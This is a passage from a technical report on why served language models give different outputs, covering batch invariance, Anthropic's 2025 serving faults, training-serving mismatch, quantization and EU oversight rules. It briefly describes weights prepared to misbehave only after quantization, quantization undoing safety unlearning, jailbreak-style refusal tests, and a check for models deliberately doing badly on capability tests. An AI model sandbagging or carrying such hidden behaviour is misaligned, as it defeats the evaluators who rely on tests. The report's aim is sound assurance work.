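With *ρ* = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, *p* is about 0.003. A 100-token answer would change in about 27 per cent of cases, and a 1,000-token answer in about 96 per cent. Cooper and colleagues' version of this calculation, which uses the whole range of shifts, typically predicted about 1.5 times the rate they measured. In their experiments, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the task.

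Calculating in 32 bits reduced the median shift to 0.000036 nats or less. By the same estimate, about 0.2 per cent of 1,000-token answers would then change. The highest rate that Cooper and colleagues measured was 0.51 per cent. More precision makes changes proportionally rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

Under bfloat16, the median gap at the first changed token was 0.125 nats. That may be a single rounding step, since bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart.

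### Why batch size matters at temperature zero

The routines that run a language model usually add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch, but the order can change with the size of the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for differences in a model's behavior is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the cores of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. The article includes a short program that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits every time.

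Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and each request in the batch needs one long sum. With 500 requests, each core can calculate whole sums. With one request, that would leave 99 cores idle, so a fast routine splits the sum among several cores and combines the parts. Splitting the sum changes how the numbers are grouped and therefore how the result is rounded. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user cannot see or control.

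Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

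Repeated runs of the same batch do not always agree. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's GH200, a rerun in the same process matched bit for bit at only 30 per cent of positions. Disabling one of cuDNN's attention routines helped, but PyTorch's deterministic mode did not. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found repeated runs identical when the researchers fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the quantization and its routines, and the number of chips sharing the weights. The exception it gives is software that adds results in the order they arrive, which has become rare in modern engines.

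### How much the scores change

A model's text can change while its final answer stays the same. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent because about as many answers became correct as became wrong, which can also happen when engineers convert an image classifier.

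Results vary much more when models reason for longer and when tests are smaller. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and its answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

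The 9-point standard deviation amounts to less than three problems, because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although more than 90 per cent of its answers diverged at some point. These results are a good reason to distrust a small difference between two models on a short test, but they do not show that one type of GPU makes a model worse.

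Differences between configurations persist under random sampling, but averaging many runs reduces them. Across six configurations, the same reasoning model's average score on the AIME problems had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 sampled runs and 0.4 points with 64.

The text around the prompt can change a model's answers more than the hardware does. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one Llama model inserts the current date into its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the model gave different answers on different GPUs for up to 37.6 per cent of problems, in a setup that would otherwise have shown no differences. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect.

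### What deterministic serving costs

A routine is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. The attention routine, which looks up the cached values of earlier tokens, is the hardest to make batch-invariant. To keep four cores busy, an ordinary routine divides a cache of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, but with a different batch it might use two parts of 500. The batch-invariant version always cuts at 256 tokens, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the number of parts depends only on the length of the request's own text.

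Such routines are somewhat slower because they cannot adapt to the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with its normal routines, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang's new deterministic mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also added a random seed for each request so that sampling above temperature zero could be repeatable too.

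vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode as well. Xin and colleagues found much higher costs when four GPUs shared a model. Compared with each engine's normal settings, the time per output token was 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The extreme figures partly reflect loads that the slower modes could not keep up with, so that requests piled up in the queue. On a single GPU with a smaller model, SGLang's mode added 39 to 49 per cent to the total response time, which is closer to LMSYS's figure. Xin and colleagues were testing a competing method, and nobody else appears to have repeated these measurements.

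Detent is based on the observation that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from the engine switching between them as the batch changes. It fixes in advance which routines to use, based on the expected traffic. This made the time per token 1 to 22 per cent longer than normal. The selection may no longer be suitable if the traffic changes. In the worst case, a selection tuned for one kind of traffic took more than four times as long on another.

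Determinism can also slow responses for users who did not ask for it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which one deterministic request forced the whole batch through the slower routines, cutting output by 56 per cent to about 415 tokens a second. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. It proposes decoding with the fast routines, checking the tokens of selected requests against a fixed calculation, and going back if they differ.

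These modes do not always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits while varying the other requests in the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, whether the same tokens were processed by prefill or decoding, and whether cached text was reused. With a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with one of its two attention libraries. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both modes failed in every category. The table gives the number of identical pairs for Gemma when both engines used the FlashAttention 3 library.

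| Engine and mode | Different batch | Different chunks | Prefill or decoding | Cached text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, normal | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

A provider that relies on such a mode therefore has to test it with its own model. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also proved that scheduling and caching cannot change a request's logits in Vosti if the compiler and several other components work correctly. Vosti was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' normal modes. The researchers' definition of determinism allows wrong answers as long as they are always the same, so a deterministic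 server with a damaged copy of the weights would pass.

Detent guarantees the same output only within one deployment, so moving the model to another type of GPU can still change its answers. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, addresses this for the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It avoids the GPUs' fast matrix units, whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document, and adds ordinary 32-bit numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the calculation. These layers gave identical bits on the three types of GPU tested. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, every answer was the same on all three, and in the remaining one, the answer to a single problem differed. The logits still differed at most positions between the H100 and the other two GPUs, because ReproFuse does not control the attention routine.

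### Three faults at Anthropic

Rounding differences are unavoidable in ordinary serving and usually harmless on average. A fault in the serving software can make answers worse, and the normal variation makes the fault harder to detect. Anthropic's postmortem describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August.

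The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

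Some users were affected more than others because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, and it took another two weeks to reach every platform.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

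The third fault was in the compiler that prepares the model for Google's TPUs, and it affected the choice of tokens. Claude normally samples with a limit called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. If the threshold is 0.99 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, the server samples from the first three. If a fault drops the first, the server samples from the other two, which should together have appeared only 39 per cent of the time.

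Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two operations could disagree about which token was most probable. For example, if one operation computed the highest probability as 0.501 and another rounded it to 0.5, a filter that kept only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 would remove the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround.

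In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch, and took out the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second compiler bug. The code used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this search should have missed only improbable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled search returned completely wrong results. The failure also depended on which operations ran before and after the search and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

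Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but Anthropic reversed the change there too as a precaution. Engineers then replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use, and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision. The repair could still slightly change which tokens passed the top-p limit.

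Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, then tried the new version on a small group of users. The company says these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also concedes that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. At first, chance variation could easily have hidden the routing fault, as it can hide a rare training fault. If a model normally answered 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly, the fault would have lowered its score by at most about 0.7 percentage points, while chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The score on a test that bypassed the faulty router would not have changed.

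Other circumstances slowed the diagnosis. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating complaints. This information comes from Anthropic itself, as does the statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but its account is unusually specific about what went wrong.

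### The same weights from different providers

The same faults affected customers of other platforms much less. On Amazon Bedrock, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. The corrupted tokens and the compiler fault did not affect either platform. So in the last days of August, a customer's chance of getting a degraded answer from the same model depended heavily on where they had bought access.

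Anyone can download open weights, so the hosts that serve a model may not share an owner or a set of checks. Each host chooses its own engine, number format, GPU type, prompt template and way of dividing the model. One host may quantize the weights to save memory while another leaves them as released. A customer who gets different answers from these two hosts cannot conclude that either has altered the model, because most long answers would differ between two types of GPU even if the weights were identical.

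Comparing accuracy is fairer but takes many questions. If one host's version is right 94 per cent of the time and another's 92 per cent, a customer would have to ask each about 2,500 questions, chosen independently, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Asking both hosts the same questions usually reduces the number needed, since easy and hard questions then affect both equally.

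### When training and generation use different engines

In reinforcement learning, the serving engine becomes part of the training toolchain. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A serving engine such as vLLM usually runs the model to generate the answers because it is fast. A separate training engine then recalculates the probability of every token and computes the gradients.

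The basic method assumes that both engines run the same model. If π(*y*) is the probability that the training engine gives to an answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) is its score, the gradient is the average of

*R*(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y*)

over answers drawn from π. But the answers actually come from the serving engine, which gives them slightly different probabilities μ(*y*). Training is then "off-policy", meaning that it learns from answers that another model wrote, even though both engines loaded the same weights.

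Training and serving engines differ for the same reasons as two servers. The serving engine decodes one token at a time, while the training engine processes the finished text at once, usually with different routines. Xin and colleagues found that an ordinary training engine exactly reproduced only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of the serving engine's token probabilities. These differences multiply over an answer. If the training engine gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1 per cent higher, it would give the whole answer a probability 2.7 times as high. In practice, the differences go in both directions and partly cancel.

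One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution by

π(*y*) / μ(*y*)

An answer that the serving engine produces too often then gets less weight in training. In a mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed after about 318 steps without this correction and ran smoothly with it.

Another approach is to make the two engines agree exactly, so that the ratio is always 1. Thinking Machines Lab did this with batch-invariant routines in both engines, and its training run was also stable without any correction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant routines designed to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference, with little loss of speed. Xin and colleagues connected a training engine to Detent and matched every token probability at every step of a 100-step run.

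They also repeated a training recipe already known to collapse in bfloat16. With ordinary engines, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 29.2 to 8.5 per cent. With matching engines, training remained stable for 600 steps and the reward reached 0.843, though each token took 18 per cent longer. The model had only 1.5 billion weights and the recipe was chosen because it fails, so the experiment shows that the mismatch can ruin a run but does not measure how often this happens.

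A remedy with less overhead, which Xin and colleagues attribute to Qi and others, is to use float16 instead of bfloat16. Float16 has 11 significant binary digits rather than eight, so each rounding error is about an eighth as large. This reduces the difference between the engines but does not eliminate it.

A repeatable training run can still contain the mismatch between the training and serving engines. After making both engines deterministic, LMSYS showed two reinforcement learning runs with identical curves. Each engine gave the same numbers every time, but the two engines' numbers still differed, and LMSYS listed matching them as future work. Repeatability in SGLang also depended on the other requests in the batch. When Xin and colleagues added one request with a different sampling method, the seeded answers to the other requests changed in all 20 tests.

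## Do safety tests on one version of a large model hold for the version users get?

Before releasing a large model, a developer tests whether it refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully and could give dangerous help to someone who wanted it. The tests run on particular versions of the model inside particular software. Users may get a different combination:

| What can differ | Example |
|---|---|
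| Checkpoint | The developer tests a copy saved before training ended and releases a later one. |
| Precision | The developer tests the model in 16 bits and a host serves it in 4. |
| System prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's messages | A company replaces the developer's instructions with its own. |
| Safety classifiers, separate programs that block some requests or replies | The classifiers run for the public but not for selected partners. |
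| Tools | The tested model could only write text, but the served one can run code. |
| Context management, which decides how much earlier text the model still sees | The software shortens a long conversation and drops an early instruction. |

Most of the published measurements concern precision, probably because researchers can change it in an open-weight model and keep everything else fixed.

### Eighty changed answers and the same score

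A large model's score, like a converted image classifier's, can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose the tested and served versions each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 40 right answers have become wrong and 40 wrong ones right. At least 8 per cent of the answers have changed, and more if some wrong answers became different wrong answers. If the questions were harmful requests and the right answer was to refuse, the served version would comply with 40 requests that the tested version had refused, even though both versions would refuse 80 per cent of the requests.

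Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models from 2023. Average accuracy over seven tasks fell by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed. They call these changes "flips". One scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and kept activations in 16, caused almost no flips.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel because wrong answers change more easily. On a multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model gave its first choice a probability that was on average 0.76 higher than its second choice's when it was right, but only 0.43 higher when it was wrong. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0 per cent of its right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones changed. A model with those rates that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of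 them and change 53 wrong ones. If between a third and a half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes flips with a simple formula. If *m* is the lead of one answer over another, and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation *σ*, the chance of a flip is

Φ(−|*m*| / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of half a standard deviation gives a 31 per cent chance of a flip, and a lead of two gives about 2 per cent. The formula somewhat overestimated the flips in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One quantized reward model reversed 2.68 per cent of its decisions, while its accuracy fell by 0.34 points, well within chance.

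The same reasoning suggests that the mistakes quantization adds will resemble those the model already made. When a small disturbance changes a model's answer, the new answer is usually the one that was already in second place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this pattern in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Only 0.18 per cent of the quantized agents' failures were new. A model that occasionally invented tools at full precision did so more often after quantization. Failures of the tested version are therefore a good guide to what to check in the served version.

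Some flips would occur even without quantization, because batch size and hardware also change a model's answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) mentions a study that counts only the flips beyond those caused by changing the engine, restarting it or altering the batch.

### Formats that lose little accuracy

Much of the evidence on quantization suggests that it largely preserves average accuracy. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models, released that year. The table shows the smallest and largest models' average scores on seven tests, and their scores on one of the seven, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

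| Format | Average, 8 billion weights | Average, 405 billion | TruthfulQA, 8 billion | TruthfulQA, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 74.1 | 86.8 | 54.5 | 65.3 |
| 8-bit floating point | 73.6 | 86.9 | 54.3 | 65.3 |
| 8-bit integers | 74.3 | 86.2 | 54.7 | 64.4 |
| 4-bit integer weights | 73.1 | 86.8 | 52.8 | 65.3 |

The largest model lost almost nothing, even with 4-bit weights. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports similar results for exam questions. Five models in 8-bit formats scored within 0.77 points of their originals, and three in 4-bit formats lost 0.43 to 1.43 points.

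However, the same number format can give different results depending on how the model is quantized. An earlier study found that the 405-billion-weight model scored 10 points lower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating point on a harder set of tests. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the quantization. Users therefore can't tell which of these results applies if a provider says only that it serves a model "in 8 bits".

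Long prompts are harder for quantized models. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 on 9,700 examples with long inputs or long answers. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. The three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points.

The worst of these methods, NF4, is the default 4-bit format in Hugging Face's library and in vLLM, according to Mekala and colleagues. With NF4, the 70-billion-weight Llama lost 59 points on a test of finding information in long texts in 26 languages, while a Qwen model of about the same size gained 0.6. On the same test, NF4 lowered scores by an average of 14 points in widely used languages other than English, but no 4-bit method lowered English scores by more than 4.6 points.

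Kurtić and colleagues had found that 4-bit weights lowered scores on a long-text test by less than 2 points. They used a different 4-bit method and averaged over texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, whereas Mekala and colleagues concentrated on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. A safety test of short English prompts could easily miss losses like these, which would matter to someone who gives a model a long document in another language.

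### Refusals can move in either direction

Studies of safety behaviour agree with each other less than studies of accuracy do. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that safety declined under every quantization technique it tested, but some techniques also retrained the model, in one case on deliberately harmful examples. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that the best 4-bit method varied across Llama and Mistral models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

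Kadadekar asked whether a developer could skip safety tests if a compressed model still wrote well (*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, 2026). The study covered 45 compressed versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, whose text quality score rose by 8 points.

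Seven of the nine versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In llama.cpp, a project for running models on personal computers, formats with about five to eight bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points, as did the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six models stored in Q4_K_M. Kadadekar worked alone and relied on AI models to judge the replies, so the exact figures need confirmation. The nine cases are still enough to show that checking how well a version writes does not replace testing its safety.

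In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) investigated why studies disagree. The main tests were registered in advance and applied to three models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 4 billion weights. One test measured how often a model continued a harmful reply that it had not started. Another used prompts written to get around refusal training.

In the first test, an AI judge compared the replies of the original and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B to 562 requests. Quantization made 68 replies harmful that had been harmless and 33 harmless that had been harmful. The net change is 35 replies, or 6.2 per cent. If quantization had no preferred direction, the two counts should be about equal, and a simple check is

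*z* = (68 − 33) / √(68 + 33) ≈ 3.5

A value that far from zero would rarely occur by chance. In the 8-bit version, the judgement changed on about 54 requests, but the net change was only about four. This gives a *z* of about 0.5, so there was no measurable loss of safety. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies without knowing which version had produced them. These labels gave a larger estimate for the 4-bit version, 19 points, with a wide margin of error.

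Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. On 400 prompts of the second kind, the original complied with 45.0 per cent and the 4-bit version with 34.8 per cent. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance did not reflect better judgement. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random ones, produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the direction of the shift. A quantized model applies the same pattern of errors to every request, so the resulting changes need not cancel out as random noise would. Q4_K_M, which has a different pattern of errors, produced no shift in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.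 A model's general loss of quality also did not predict the change in its refusals. Evidence about one 4-bit copy of a model therefore may not hold for another.

### Truthfulness and the system prompt

4-bit quantization seems to reduce truthfulness less, at least on simple statements. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 to label statements as true or false. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 was right on 97.2 per cent of simple statements, and its 4-bit versions on 95.1 per cent (AWQ) and 96.8 per cent (GPTQ). One 2-bit version scored 68.5 per cent on simple statements and 49.4 per cent on statements containing "not". The 4-bit results also varied with the method. On pairs of statements joined by "and", AWQ lowered one Qwen model's score from 91.8 to 73.7 per cent, while GPTQ raised it to 93.4.

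Fu and colleagues also put instructions before the questions. Rewording a request for honesty made little difference, but the quantized models often gave false answers when told to lie. Full-precision models can also follow an instruction to lie, so this result is better evidence about system prompts than about quantization. This means a truthfulness score measured with one system prompt may not hold under another.

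### Behaviour that appears only after rounding

Quantization can also undo a deliberate change to a model. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge by adjusting the weights after training, and many of the adjustments may be small. If a developer moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the quantized format stores weights in steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the adjustment is lost. When this happens to enough weights, the knowledge can return.

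The effect can also be intentional. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which someone had prepared a model's weights so that it was harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized. Tests of the full-precision model would not reveal the problem, so whoever distributes the quantized version has to test that version.

### The software around the model

The software around a model also affects what users can do with it. A program called a harness gives the model its task, carries out the actions the model outputs and returns the results to the model. If evaluators test for dangerous abilities with a weaker harness than customers have, the test could understate what customers can do with the model.

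Two products can use the same model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A test showing that Fable 5 blocks a request is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5 would block it.

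Testing a model without safeguards can sometimes provide evidence about the abilities of the version users get. If the model cannot complete a dangerous task without safeguards, adding a classifier is unlikely to make it succeed. But this inference requires the tested version to have tools and a harness at least as good as the ones users will have.

### Which version the system cards describe

Recent system cards often distinguish between versions of a model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for both the fully trained model and a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no safety restrictions. In a test on running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run one autonomously. The fully trained model refused the tasks, which shows how it responds to ordinary users but not what it is able to do. Anthropic's card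 for Opus 4.8 specifies that some of its cybersecurity results are for the model "operating without safeguards".

Some safety evidence comes from unfinished versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check of 1,000 transcripts for signs that the model had refused dangerous-capability tests or deliberately done badly on them. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots and the final model. Testing snapshots gives early warning, but applying the results to the released model requires an argument that later training did not change the behaviour.

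Labels such as "helpful-only" and "without safeguards" describe a model's training and protections, but not its number format, serving engine or context management. An outsider would also need those details to repeat a test on the served model.

### When the EU code requires new tests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also include the system prompt, explain how each evaluation was done, and compare scores across versions and test settings.

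Under the code, the software around a model and the computing power available when it is used can affect risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix also requires tests to match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, for example by using suitable tools and prompts.

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities after further training, access to more tools, or more computing power at run time. If a deliberate change requires an update to the report, the provider must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The assessment can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still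 apply.

The examples do not mention precision. A provider moving from 16 to 8 bits could cite the accuracy results to argue that nothing material had changed. The refusal studies would make that argument much weaker for a move to 4 bits. But a provider may have no grounds for an update until it has tested the quantized version. The code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" that each provider defines, so a provider could address this by making any change of precision a trigger.

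Outside evaluators may not get access to the quantized version either. The code requires providers to give them the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. A cheaper quantized version that most customers used could be neither. According to the European Commission, the signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The taskforce could decide whether changing a model's numerical precision makes it a different version.

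The commitments apply to the provider that signs. Another company may compress a signatory's open-weight model and distribute the copy. The chapter recognizes the importance of cooperating with such "downstream modifiers", but the signatory's Model Report may describe a model that few of the copy's users run.

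## What would implementation assurance for a served large model require?

The aviation objectives assume one fixed combination of weights, program and processor, which a provider of a large model does not have. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper does not cover large language models, which EASA left to later issues. Applying the objectives to served models is therefore a proposal, although providers already do some of what it would require.

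| Aviation objective | Counterpart for a served model | Does it carry over? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the model exactly | A full specification, with a reference implementation | Yes | Practice for at least one open-weight model |
| Set a tolerance before conversion | A limit on how far token probabilities may move | Only as a statistical limit | Tested in research |
| Test on the target hardware | Tests of every serving configuration | Yes, but the number of tests multiplies | Partial practice |
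| Analyse the impact of each change | Tests chosen by what the change could affect | With changes | Mostly proposal |
| Monitor the system in service | Recalculation of a sample of live answers | Yes, and it can find more than in aviation | Proposal, with working software |
| Trace behaviour to requirements | None for open-ended questions | No | None |

### A reference and a tolerance

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists what a specification has to fix: the architecture and weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the random seed. A provider would also have to specify the prompt template, since a date inserted into the prompt can change more answers than a new GPU does. The reference implementation is a trusted copy of the software that follows this specification. It can be slow, because it only has to check a sample.

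Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 model, already compares other companies' versions of the model with a reference. Karvonen and colleagues report that some of these versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference, by a coarse measure of how the model called tools.

The verifier feeds the provider's finished text into the reference implementation, which calculates the scores at every position from the same preceding tokens the provider's model had. Comparing finished answers within a tolerance would not work, because one changed token can change everything after it. Scoring the finished text also takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the reference can use prefill, which is often three to five times as fast as decoding.

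Choosing the limit is the difficult part. A limit tighter than the median shift of 0.063 nats that Cooper and colleagues measured between types of GPU would reject hardware that runs the model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues found a harder case in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. Hugging Face's software and vLLM ran the same weights in the same format, but their scores differed about as much as when vLLM stored its key-value cache in 8 bits. A limit that accepts both programs therefore probably accepts the 8-bit cache too. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face's software out of their main baseline and wrote that users must decide which differences to accept.

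They also suggest a simpler method, which is to make a small deliberate change to the reference, such as using an 8-bit cache, and accept any difference no larger than the one this change causes. This is practical, but it bases the tolerance on noise in the software, whereas aviation developers can base it on how well the function has to perform.

### What 48 configurations cost

Anthropic's routing fault at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model. Suppose a similar fault ruins the answers to one in ten of the requests it affects, so that 8 requests in 10,000 fail. For a failure rate *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, which here is 3/0.0008, or 3,750. If the provider uses three types of hardware, four batching regimes, two precisions and two decoding modes, it has 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations, and testing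 them all takes about 180,000 prompts per release.

At 500 tokens each, the answers would total 90 million tokens and cost $270 to generate at three dollars per million. Judging them by hand would take 3,000 hours at a minute each, so a program has to find the failures. Comparing the scores with the reference's is a good way to do this because nobody has to know the right answer.

Automatic comparison can produce false alarms. If each configuration has a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in 48 configurations is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38 per cent. To keep the overall rate at 1 per cent, the provider would need to limit the false-alarm rate for each configuration to about 0.02 per cent, and a stricter limit makes small faults harder to detect.

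One way to save effort is to test every pair of settings instead of every combination, which takes 12 configurations and 45,000 prompts. This would catch a fault that appears only with a particular chip and batch size, but it could miss one that depends on several settings at once, as Anthropic's compiler fault did.

The other is to separate faults that affect every answer from rare ones. Four-bit weights alter nearly every calculation, so a few hundred tokens are enough to reveal them. At 5,000 tokens per configuration, a check for such faults takes 240,000 tokens in total. A provider could therefore run it after every software change and keep the 180,000 prompts for major releases.

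Both kinds of test have to enter the system where users' requests do. Otherwise they bypass the router.

### Changes and monitoring after release

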